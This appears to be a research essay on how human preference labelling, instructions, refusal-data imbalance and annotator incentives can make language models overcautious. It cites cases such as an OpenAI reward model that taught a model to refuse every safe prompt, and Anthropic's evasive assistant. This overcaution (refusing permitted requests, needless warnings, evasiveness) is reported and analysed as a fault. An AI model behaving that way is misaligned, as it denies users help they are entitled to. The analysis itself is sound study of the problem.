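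If this applies to AI answers, it would favour caution on the red-teaming task. A detailed answer to a risky request offers a lot of help and some danger, so it resembles the enriched option. A bland refusal resembles the impoverished one, although its unhelpfulness is also an obvious drawback. Workers looking for the worse reply would focus on the danger and pick the detailed answer as worse, so the refusal would win.

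The experiment has not replicated well. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. The table gives the share of participants who favoured the enriched option in the seven problems with two options. In the "reject" columns, favouring it means rejecting the other option.

| Problem | 1993, choose | 1993, reject | 2021, choose | 2021, reject |
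| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custody | 64% | 45% | 54% | 53% |
| Holiday | 67% | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Course | 75% | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| First lottery | 75% | 50% | 82% | 69% |
| Second lottery | 77% | 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Ice cream | 72% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| Election candidate | 21% | 8% | 9% | 29% |

In 1993 the enriched option did better in the choosing task every time. In the replication, this was clearly true only of two lottery problems. The candidate problem and the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, showed the opposite effect. The other four showed no clear effect, and the average effect across all eight was close to zero. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had also failed to reproduce the custody result.

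Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for a rival theory. Douglas Wedell argued in 1997 that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so choosing exaggerates whatever difference they already see between the options. The lopsided problems fit this theory, since the popular lotteries lost support and the unpopular candidate gained some when participants had to reject an option. Some people may instead have misread the reversed question and named the option they liked. If 20 to 26% of the rejecting group did so, that would roughly produce the three lopsided results. However, leaving out participants who failed attention checks didn't change the findings.

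Both explanations predict that asking for the worse option pulls results towards an even split. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured refusals on harmful requests, so the reversed wording would have weakened the recorded preference for refusals. It is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's evasive models. The narrow question about harm and the way the conversations continued are more plausible causes. Anthropic's two questions were also not opposites in Shafir's sense, because one was about help and the other about harm.

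### The instruction to mark down evasion

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. Their earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

They also told the workers who compared their new models that, if two replies were similarly harmless, they should choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful one over the more evasive one. With this instruction, the third pair in the wifi example has a winner.

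The researchers used Elo, a rating system from chess, to turn the workers' choices into scores. A 100-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time (0.58 in log-odds). The earlier project had found a large gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The gap was much smaller under the new instruction, and the harmlessness score of the model trained for both fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that this model was becoming more evasive and that the workers were penalizing the evasiveness, as instructed.

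If nothing else had changed, the shrinking of that gap would measure the effect of the instruction. But several other things had changed:

- The new workers came from the company Surge AI, whereas the earlier ones came mostly from the platforms MTurk and Upwork.
- Anthropic had improved the underlying language models.
- The models trained on human feedback started from a different version of the language model than before.

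Nobody had workers judge the same replies under both instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown, although its direction is what one would expect.

The instruction also doesn't explain why the new assistant was almost never evasive, because Anthropic used it only to test finished models. The difference came from how Anthropic trained the assistant. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to a list of written principles, and these rewrites were rarely evasive. An AI model then compared pairs of replies using similar principles, and those judgements replaced the human labels for harm. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

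Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) provide a clearer contrast in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* because they scored the same models in two ways. One model, trained to do what is best for humanity without any helpfulness data, became evasive partway through training. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it said that it wasn't designed to advise on such questions and recommended trusted human experts.

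Kundu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare an evasive model with others, with instructions to punish evasiveness when both replies were harmless. The model's harmlessness rating in these comparisons had fallen by the end of training. They also used an absolute score from 0 to 4, given by a model trained to predict how harmful people would find a whole conversation. By that score, the evasive model was the most harmless of the three they tested. They attribute the disagreement between the two measures to evasiveness, which was penalised only in the comparisons.

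The instruction probably explains much of this reversal, but the two measures differed in other ways. People compared two replies in conversations they had written themselves, whereas the absolute score came from a model that rated replies to 64 fixed prompts. Even so, a developer who had looked only at that score would have concluded that the most evasive model was the safest.

### Helpfulness first, then harmlessness

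OpenAI changed its priorities between training and testing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers. When an answer could be either helpful or harmless but not both, the contractors put helpfulness first in the training data. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. The researchers had put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left to future work.

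As an exception, the evaluation instructions allowed contractors to prefer a much more helpful answer over one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as medicine, law or therapy. The ibuprofen answer with the warning should therefore usually win in the evaluation, while the direct answer had a better chance in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues didn't have contractors judge the same pairs under both priorities, so their results can't show how much the change in priorities affected the choices.

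Putting helpfulness first did not stop InstructGPT from sometimes giving long, hedging answers to simple questions, even when one answer was fairly clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility (openness about the limits of one's knowledge). At Anthropic, by contrast, similar advice didn't seem to stop workers from preferring confident replies. Neither team tested its explanation by removing the advice. OpenAI worked closely with a small group of contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat, which may have made them more likely to follow the advice.

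OpenAI at first had contractors mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to speculate too much about how someone might use the answer. OpenAI replaced the label with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A vague question about potential harm could well favour caution, since an annotator can imagine someone misusing almost any useful answer but hardly any refusal.

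### Examples teach more than the rule

Instructions usually contain examples, and people may copy features that the developer never meant as rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset shared a simple word pattern, such as starting with "How long", and about 61% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern.

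That could just mean that the pattern suits the task. So Parmar and colleagues had ten people write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. In the first task, on how long events last, 68% of the questions followed the usual pattern when the instructions had examples and 38% when they didn't. In the second, on working out who a text refers to, the figures were 32% and 8%. In log-odds, these are shifts of about 1.2 and 1.7. The test was small, but it changed only the instructions.

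It also concerned writing questions rather than judging answers. A writer can copy an example directly, while an annotator can only favour answers that resemble it. If annotators do this, Anthropic's praise for the reply that recommended a vet could have taught workers that good advice ends with a referral, even when nobody needs one. More examples wouldn't necessarily help, because workers exaggerated the pattern in several datasets that had relatively many. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each worker a different random selection. For caution, the selection would have to include answers that lose because of a pointless warning as well as answers that win because of a useful one.

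### What written policies leave to annotators

Laboratories now describe the behaviour they want in much more detail than Anthropic did for its crowdworkers in 2022. One reason is that annotators fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. For example, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured answers that gave users a US suicide hotline wherever in the world they were.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 document on how its models should behave, treats needless warnings and refusals of reasonable requests as faults. It also says that a model should be open about declining but doesn't always have to give its reasons. In the 2022 test, by contrast, workers favoured replies that explained the objection. An annotator applying the newer policy to the wifi example might accept the flat refusal that was marked down under the older instruction.

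The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best for all of them. This differs from asking annotators which of two answers they would like to receive. An annotator who knows they are healthy may find the ibuprofen warning useless, but still want it included after considering everyone who might ask.

There is better evidence that wording matters when developers have AI models apply such policies directly. Kundu and colleagues had an AI model label the same pairs of answers under different written principles, so any difference between the resulting reward models had to come from the principles. Detailed principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, worked slightly better on those traits than a general principle about the good of humanity. The general principle worked well only with their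 largest reward model. They did not run this comparison for caution. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues found that their model could become preachy after too much training, and that its behaviour seemed to improve when they rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. They judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

A written policy can settle which kinds of caution count as faults, but annotators still have to recognise them in a particular answer. Whether a warning about a medicine is needless, for example, depends on the medicine and the person taking it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks answers to factual questions from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An annotator who doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe after two glasses of wine can't tell whether a hedged answer is right, and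 so whether it ranks second or fourth.

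## Can the set of answers shown make a model overcautious?

Annotators can understand a policy, judge every answer correctly, and still produce data that trains a model to refuse harmless requests. If the data contains many good refusals of harmful requests but few bad refusals of safe ones, a reward model trained on it may score refusals highly for any request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened at OpenAI.

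### A model that refused every safe request

The project covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under OpenAI's written policy for the experiment, the model had to refuse some requests briefly and decline others with more care, for instance when a user said they wanted to harm themselves. It also had to answer safe requests on the same subjects, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a historical event.

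The annotators knew this policy and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they generated four answers with a model trained only to be helpful, and rated each answer from 1 to 7. When the model should have refused, they gave a perfect refusal a 7, a long-winded one a lower rating, and an answer with forbidden content a 1. They also copied one of the four answers or wrote their own to serve as the ideal answer. The researchers then turned the ratings into pairs for the reward model.

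Annotators in this task gave absolute ratings and never had to pick a winner between two answers they liked equally, so overcaution doesn't require a forced choice. Their guidelines were also broader than Anthropic's question, "which is more harmful?", because they covered the quality of refusals.

The first model trained on these data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, and so also earned a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the mix of answers. They had asked annotators for four diverse answers per prompt, but hadn't told them how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a badly rated refusal among their answers, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. This ratio fits the number of prompts in the training set, where 2,679 safe prompts and 2,679 that called for a flat refusal would give about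 893 bad refusals and 2,679 good ones.

Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The rest came from helpfulness comparisons, which included no requests for potentially unsafe content and so provided little information about when to refuse. The small amount of safety data could therefore largely determine how the reward model scored refusals.

### How ten correct labels can mislead

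A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer has ten pairs of answers, all to questions that contain the word "kill".

| Pairs | Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | How do I kill my neighbour's dog? | Refusal | Instructions |
| 2 | How do I kill a Linux process? | Clear instructions | Refusal |
| 3 | How do I kill a Linux process? | Clear instructions | Muddled instructions |

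All ten labels are correct. Now suppose the reward model can detect refusal wording, such as "I can't help with that", but can't yet tell the two questions apart. It can only give refusal wording the same bonus, w, on both. Seven pairs contain a refusal, and the refusal wins five of them, so the Bradley-Terry model fits best at

w = ln(5 / 2) ≈ 0.92

The last three pairs have no effect on w, because neither answer in each pair contains a refusal. The reward model now scores a refusal of the Linux question 0.92 higher than clear instructions, although no annotator preferred such a refusal. With OpenAI's ratio of three to one, the bonus would be ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

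Training can turn this bonus into a strong tendency to refuse. Under the idealised training formula with β = 5, a model that initially refuses the Linux question 10% of the time ends up refusing it 92% of the time.

To rebalance the data, the developer replaces the muddled instructions in the last three pairs with refusals. Refusals now win five pairs and lose five, so w = ln(5 / 5) = 0. The preferred answer in each pair hasn't changed, but refusal wording no longer predicts which answer wins, so the reward model can fit the data better only by learning to distinguish the two questions.

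Real reward models can partly distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, so the bonus should matter most for safe requests that look dangerous. OpenAI's faulty reward model gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. That was probably enough to cause overcaution, because a model that refused everything would score well on harmful requests and lose almost nothing on safe ones, without having to learn to distinguish them.

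Leaving answers out of the task can make a model overcautious, and this can matter as much as how annotators judge the answers they see. This effect is separate from interface bias. A developer could show the same ten pairs on two screens, find no difference in the labels (b = 0), and still train an overcautious model.

### Adding the missing refusals

To correct the data, Mu and colleagues compiled a list of about 50 refusals by hand. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from the list. The model they trained on the corrected data answered about 84% of the safe prompts in their internal evaluation, while the first model had answered none.

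This is good evidence that the missing refusals caused much of the problem, because the correction changed the rejected answers but not the ideal ones. But this wasn't a controlled experiment. The paper describes the first model only briefly, and results from this kind of training vary between runs.

The researchers then compared three models, using the corrected data for the one trained on human safety labels. Team members judged the answers for the first two columns of results without knowing which model had written them. An automatic check produced the last column, which covers 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

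| Training | Safe prompts answered | Answers free of unsafe content | Same, on unsafe WildChat prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety data | 84.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Human safety data made the model very safe, but even after the correction it answered 13 percentage points fewer safe prompts than the model trained only on helpfulness data. The balance of refusals therefore doesn't explain all of its caution. One possible reason is that human labels agreed with an automatic tool on only 85% of the training prompts that the tool marked as safe to answer. The remaining over-refusal also depended on the prompts, as the same model answered 95.5% of XSTest, a public set of safe questions with alarming words.

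The rule-based rewards in the last row avoid the problem differently, by using an AI to grade answers during training. The grader estimates whether simple statements about an answer are true, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgemental". A formula turns these estimates into points, which the researchers add to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. If the model refuses a safe request, it loses points immediately, even if no annotator has rated a similar refusal.

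The formula's weights also have to come from examples, but the researchers could generate the ones they needed. For a request that the model should refuse, they generated a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content, so the set of answers was complete by design. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. When they added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data, a medium-sized model's over-refusals fell by about 16 percentage points.

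The mix of requests in the final stage of training also affects how cautious a model becomes. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of harmful to safe prompts at that stage and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Anthropic had adjusted the same ratio in 2022 when working on its evasive assistant.

### The US suicide hotline

Showing annotators a complete set of answers doesn't help if they reward the wrong one. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, OpenAI annotators ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured answers that included a US suicide hotline.

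Those annotators had a sensible aim, but the instructions didn't say whether it mattered where the user lived, so they had to decide for themselves. To fix this, the developer would have to clarify the instructions and then relabel the answers or collect new ones, which is expensive. Adding more bad refusals to the data would not have solved the problem.

Some developers now write such choices down in advance. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a policy that specifies when its model should offer supportive resources such as a helpline, when it should refuse with a brief explanation, and when it should answer only the harmless part of a request. Annotators can use such a policy to judge when a referral is appropriate, but they would still need to know which country's helpline to prefer.

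### Safe requests that look harmful

Developers can also include the missing refusals in their data from the start. For an earlier Nvidia model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pairing safe answers to safe prompts with deliberate over-refusals labelled as rejected, so every safe prompt had a losing refusal, as in OpenAI's corrected data. For harmful prompts, the rejected answer was unsafe.

A model can over-refuse often even if refusals lose in most of its training pairs. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used an AI model and a set of written rules to label 465 pairs. In 373 of them, a helpful answer beat an unjustified refusal, while in 90 a justified refusal beat a harmful answer. The simple reward model from the "kill" example would learn a penalty of about 1.4 for refusing. Yet the model they trained on these pairs refused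 40.8% of 1,319 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. That figure is hard to interpret without the model's refusal rate before training, since the pairs may have reduced a stronger habit of refusing.

Their second experiment is more informative because it kept the answers fixed and changed only the labels. An AI judge relabelled 443 of the pairs, reversing 93 labels. The model trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of the safe prompts, compared with 40.5% for the one trained on the original labels. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. In most of the original pairs, the rejected answer was a refusal, so many of the reversals probably made a refusal the preferred answer. The labels therefore affected over-refusal, but reversing a fifth of them raised the rate by only 5 percentage points. No people labelled the pairs, and neither set of labels is known to be correct.

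The data also contained almost no answers between full help and refusal. The preferred answer was a partial one in only 2 of the 465 pairs. If other safety datasets have the same gap, it might help explain why public reward models gave partial compliance such low scores.

The type of safe request seems to matter more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two sets of harmless examples used alongside safety training: about 22,000 general instructions, and 248 requests written to contain the cues that trigger refusals. Over-refusal remained strong with the larger set, while the smaller set gave a better balance between safety and usefulness. This fits the "kill" example, in which pairs without a refusal had no effect on the bonus. Similarly, training on thousands of recipes and travel plans does little to teach a model that killing a Linux process is harmless.

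In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that simply increasing the amount of safety data tended to make models "overly safe" and less helpful. They give the example of confusing acetaminophen (paracetamol), an ordinary painkiller, with acetomorphine, which is heroin. A Llama model trained on 14,000 selected safety examples with a modified method scored 0.90 for safety on harmful requests from real users, compared with 0.78 when trained on 60,000 examples with ordinary DPO. Because the training method also changed, the whole difference can't be attributed to the selection of examples.

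Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why correct labels may not prevent overcaution. They studied gradients, the directions in which training examples change a model's parameters. Examples that paired harmful requests with refusals produced similar gradients, so their effects added up. These gradients were also closer to the gradients for refusing safe requests that look harmful than to those for answering them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can therefore make it more likely to refuse similar safe ones, even when the data include the right answers to the safe requests.

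Stock refusal phrases add to overcaution. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each safe answer in the training data into a refusal statement and the reasons for it. Training only on the reasons reduced false refusals and rarely made models less safe. The standard refusal statements had encouraged models to rely on superficial cues instead of the meaning of the request, much as the reward model in the "kill" example relied on refusal wording.

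Training on targeted examples can reduce overcaution. Fine-tuning on *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset about over-refusal, made models without explicit reasoning refuse fewer safe requests, with little loss of general ability. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixed harmless prompts into safety training to keep the model from refusing constantly. Most of these newer experiments trained models directly on example answers or used automatic rewards, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for the effects of human comparisons.

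### Counting refusals by type of request

Developers need to count winning and losing refusals separately for safe and harmful requests, because an overall count can hide an imbalance within either group. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained models to predict which answers the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had chosen. Adding a refusal indicator to their best model raised its accuracy only from 72% to 74%, while a toxicity score raised it to 78%. The refusal indicator may have added little because the model could already detect most refusals from the text. But refusals could also win on harmful requests and lose on safe ones, which would make them a poor predictor overall even if annotators had strong and sensible preferences.

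The imbalance can also favour too little caution, as in the arena votes that Movva and colleagues relabelled.

Outsiders can rarely check the balance of answers in commercial data. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (*Cannot or Should Not?*, 2024) collected and classified 8,650 refusals from public datasets, but noted that developers' own training datasets remain largely proprietary. Mu and colleagues could identify the shortage of bad refusals because they had the reward model's data.

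## What do pay, time limits and quality checks reward?

Annotators sometimes have a reason to choose an answer they don't think is better. Most are paid, and someone checks at least part of their work. If a checker disagrees with a choice, the annotator may lose the payment for the task, a bonus or the job. Annotators who want to keep the work therefore have to consider which choice is easier to defend, and that may be the cautious answer.

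### When caution is the safer bet

Suppose an annotator compares the direct ibuprofen answer with the caveated one, knowing that a checker will review the choice. Let q be the chance that the checker calls the direct answer unsafe, and L the penalty for having chosen it in that case. Let M be the penalty for choosing the cautious answer when the checker thinks the direct one was fine. The direct answer then has an expected penalty of qL and the cautious one of (1 − q)M, so the cautious choice pays when

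q > M / (M + L)

Suppose an annotator receives penalty L for choosing the direct answer when the checker favours the cautious one, and penalty M for the opposite mistake. If L is nine times M, the annotator should choose the cautious answer whenever the chance that the checker favours it is above 10%. An annotator who is 85% sure that the checker will favour the direct answer should therefore still choose the cautious one. With equal penalties the threshold is 50%, and the annotator picks whichever answer the checker is more likely to favour. If the developer punishes over-refusal more heavily, so that M is nine times L, the threshold rises to 90% and the penalties push annotators towards direct answers.

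Suppose that q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a project's pairs, and that annotators care only about penalties.

| Penalties | Threshold | Cautious choices | Shift in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L = 9M | 10% | 90% | +2.2 |
| L = M | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| M = 9L | 90% | 10% | −2.2 |

Under these assumptions the shift equals ln(L/M). A ratio of only 1.5 would produce the 0.41 in the first ibuprofen example.

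Real annotators also have opinions, and developers check only some of their work. If the developer checks a fraction *a* of the choices, switching to the cautious answer saves an annotator *a* × [qL − (1 − q)M] on average. With L at $9, M at $1, q at 30% and *a* at 5%, that is 10 cents, and many people would give up 10 cents to report what they really think. But rare checks can still have a strong effect when the annotator's job is at stake. If each unsafe choice that a checker caught carried a 1% chance of losing a job worth $20,000, L would be $200 and the saving would be about $3 per choice.

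No published experiment seems to have varied penalties, pay or checks and then measured the effect on annotators' preference for cautious answers. Developers also don't publish their penalties, so outsiders can't tell whether L is usually larger than M. Lambert lists related questions as open, including how paid annotators compare with volunteers and whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values.

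In a simple experiment, two groups would judge the same pairs for the same average pay, but one would lose more pay for unsafe choices and the other for needlessly cautious ones. About 400 independent judgements per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 60% cautious choices. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence has to come from research on quality control, accountability and working conditions.

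### Gold questions, agreement and approval rates

Many annotation projects include gold questions, to which the developer already knows the answers. An annotator who misses too many loses a bonus or access to the task. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can inspect only a sample of an annotator's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. The paper's theory implies that a good gold question has a highly certain answer and looks like the ordinary questions around it. In its experiments with preference data, such questions revealed more about annotators' behaviour than traditional attention checks.

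Gold questions need answers that are certain, so those that contain a refusal may mostly be pairs in which the refusal is better. Hardly anyone disputes that a refusal is better than instructions for poisoning a dog, so that pair makes a good gold question. Whether the ibuprofen answer needs its warning is much less certain, so a developer would probably leave that pair out. If refusals win eight of the ten gold pairs that contain one, an annotator who always picks the refusal gets 80% of those pairs right. Annotators who learn from their results could then pick up the same false rule as the reward model in the "kill" example. A developer could prevent this by adding gold pairs in which the refusal is clearly worse, such as one where it refuses to explain how to stop a Linux process. With equal numbers of both kinds, an annotator who always picks the refusal would get only 50% right.

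When no answer is certain, a developer can reward annotators for agreeing with one another. This encourages them to predict the majority. Suppose an annotator prefers the direct ibuprofen answer but expects 60% of the others to choose the caveated one. Choosing the caveated answer gives them a 60% chance of the bonus, compared with 40% for the one they prefer. If everyone reasons this way, they all vote for the caveated answer, even though 40% prefer the direct one.

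Agreement scoring favours caution only if annotators expect others to be cautious, and that expectation may be wrong. For example, only 30% of annotators might prefer the caveated answer, while all of them assume that the developer wants warnings and that the others will choose accordingly. They would then all pick the caveated answer and collect the bonus. The developer would see perfect agreement, and the annotators couldn't tell from their results that most of them disagreed with the label.

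On open platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the person who posted a task can reject the work. A rejection denies the worker payment and lowers an approval rate that other employers use to decide who may take their tasks. Employers commonly require a rate of 95%. A worker with 96 approvals out of 100 would fall below that after two more rejections, so a rejected label can cost far more than the few cents the task paid. Newcomers face the greatest risk, because one rejection lowers their approval rate more than that of a worker with thousands of completed tasks.

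Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking annotators against an expert works poorly for preferences because annotators can legitimately disagree. The trained model's quality is also a noisy measure of how well any one person labels. They propose monitoring annotators' self-consistency instead and basing bonuses on it.

A self-consistency check removes the incentive to guess what an expert would say, so it should weaken the pull towards whichever answer the expert seems to want. But it also rewards annotators who always choose the answer with a warning, because their choices are consistent, and it may penalise thoughtful annotators who change their minds about a close pair. It is therefore better at catching random clicking than at catching a habit of choosing caution.

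### Paying people to report what they think

Economists and computer scientists have designed payments for questions without a verifiable answer. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The payment has one part for accurate predictions and another for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

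score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose annotators predict on average that 75% will choose the caveated ibuprofen answer and 25% the direct one, but the real split is 60–40. Choosing the caveat then scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22, and choosing the direct answer scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47. The minority earns more, so an exaggerated belief that everyone prefers warnings no longer pays.

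The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. People who like the direct answer usually give a higher estimate of its popularity than people who dislike it. They should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate its popularity, so answering honestly gives them the highest expected reward. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium (the best strategy if everyone else is honest) in a large group whose members start from shared assumptions. Preference projects often collect only one or a few labels per pair, far too few for this method, and asking annotators to predict others' answers takes extra time.

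In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested more than a dozen social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about a website's content. Most of the incentives had weak effects. Only the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers clearly improved accuracy. Both combined money with a reason to think about what others would answer.

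This experiment is good evidence that incentives can change labels, but it doesn't show that penalties for disagreement would make preference labels more honest. The researchers could check the answers to its questions, and the majority is often right on such questions, so predicting the majority leads people towards the correct answer. On a question of taste, such as whether a warning is worth the extra reading, annotators who predict the majority are no longer giving the opinion that the developer wanted to collect.

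Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to those of a peer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a version that subtracts the agreement one would expect without any attention to the item:

payment = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

If two honest annotators each choose the cautious answer 60% of the time, their answers on unrelated pairs would match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If they agree on 70% of shared pairs, they earn the difference, 18 points. Two annotators who always choose the cautious answer match on shared and unrelated pairs alike, so they earn nothing.

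This works only if the developer records each choice as "cautious" or "direct". If the developer records "A" or "B" and randomises the order, annotators who always choose the cautious answer still agree on every shared pair, but on only half of the unrelated ones. They earn 50 points, while the two honest annotators earn about 20. The payment can discourage a blanket rule only if the developer anticipated that rule.

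People may also find ways to agree without being honest. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had groups of online workers play a repeated game under an earlier peer-prediction scheme. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most players paid a flat amount told the truth. Annotators usually can't coordinate so easily on a single pair, but they could follow a rule such as "choose the one with the warning" without discussing it.

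### Paying annotators who skip

Another approach is to let workers skip questions they are unsure about. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2015) combines skipping with gold questions. A worker's bonus starts at a small amount. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/T, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer reduces it to zero. A worker who is right with probability p should therefore answer only if p is above T. With T at 0.5, each correct gold answer doubles the bonus. With T at 0.8, workers should skip anything they are less than 80% sure of. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, errors fell significantly at the same or lower cost.

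Those tasks had correct answers, but in a preference task the worker has to be sure of the developer's verdict, and allowing skips doesn't necessarily remove bias from the remaining labels. If the earlier annotator with L = 9 and M = 1 also has an "unsure" button that carries a penalty of 0.5, they pick the direct answer when q is below 5.6%, click "unsure" when it is between 5.6% and 50%, and pick the cautious answer when it is higher. If q is again spread evenly, they pick the cautious answer 50% of the time, down from 90% without the button, but they pick the direct answer only 5.6% of the time. If the developer drops the "unsure" clicks, the cautious answer is still preferred in 90% of the remaining labels.

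The button is still useful, because the 44% of "unsure" clicks would be a sign that something was wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends not penalising annotators for using such options and tracking how often they do, since a high rate may point to ambiguous items or unclear criteria. In this simple model, though, an annotator who thinks only about penalties would click the button almost every time if doing so carried no penalty. Removing the unequal penalties would deal with the cause of the bias.

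### Choices that others will judge

Even without money at stake, people choose differently when they expect someone to judge them. To test whether people choose what they can best justify, Simonson had 372 business students choose between products. He promised half of them confidentiality and told the other half that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications.

The students who expected evaluation were more susceptible to the attraction effect, in which adding a plainly inferior product makes the one that beats it more popular. The compromise effect grew by only 2.6 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant, although it had grown significantly in a pilot with 147 students. Simonson suggests that the threat of evaluation was less convincing at two of the three universities in the larger study.

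Neither effect can occur with only two answers on the screen, but some of the students chose between two products. The higher-quality, more expensive beer won 64% of choices in the confidential group and 73% in the group that expected evaluation. A car with a smoother ride but worse fuel economy won 33% and 44%. The differences are 0.42 and 0.47 in log-odds, and with about 60 students in each group, either could easily be chance. Simonson attributed the beer results to students expecting others to think better of them for choosing quality. Annotators could similarly choose the answer that makes them look responsible.

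Simonson also asked 100 other students how the class would react to each choice. They thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism, but no easier to justify. Some described people who habitually pick the middle as "wishy washy". In annotation, a checker who only marks errors rewards choices that nobody will criticise, while a developer who asks for reasons rewards choices that are easy to explain. A vague, balanced answer might therefore do well when checkers only mark errors and badly when annotators have to name its merits.

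Accountability can also improve judgement. In their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that whether it does depends on the audience and the timing. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend their decision. People think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain how they reached it. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask, and its view should be unknown.

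Annotators usually know something about the audience's view, because the developer has given them guidelines. The review therefore suggests that checking will push labels towards the policy as annotators understand it. That should increase caution if they think the developer cares most about avoiding harm, and reduce it if the guidelines treat needless warnings as a fault. A developer who wants independent judgement could ask annotators to explain how they weighed the answers, and then grade their reasoning, without revealing which answer it prefers.

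### What a written justification does

Requiring an explanation makes people accountable for each choice, but it takes time. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to justify their ratings of how relevant web pages were to a search. Across 10,000 judgements, explanations made the ratings more reliable, and experienced workers took almost no extra time. This is a good argument for requiring explanations when a task has a fairly clear standard.

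Having to explain a personal preference can change what people choose. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who first had to analyse their reasons chose humorous posters more often than the others, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. The researchers attributed this to people favouring whatever they can easily put into words.

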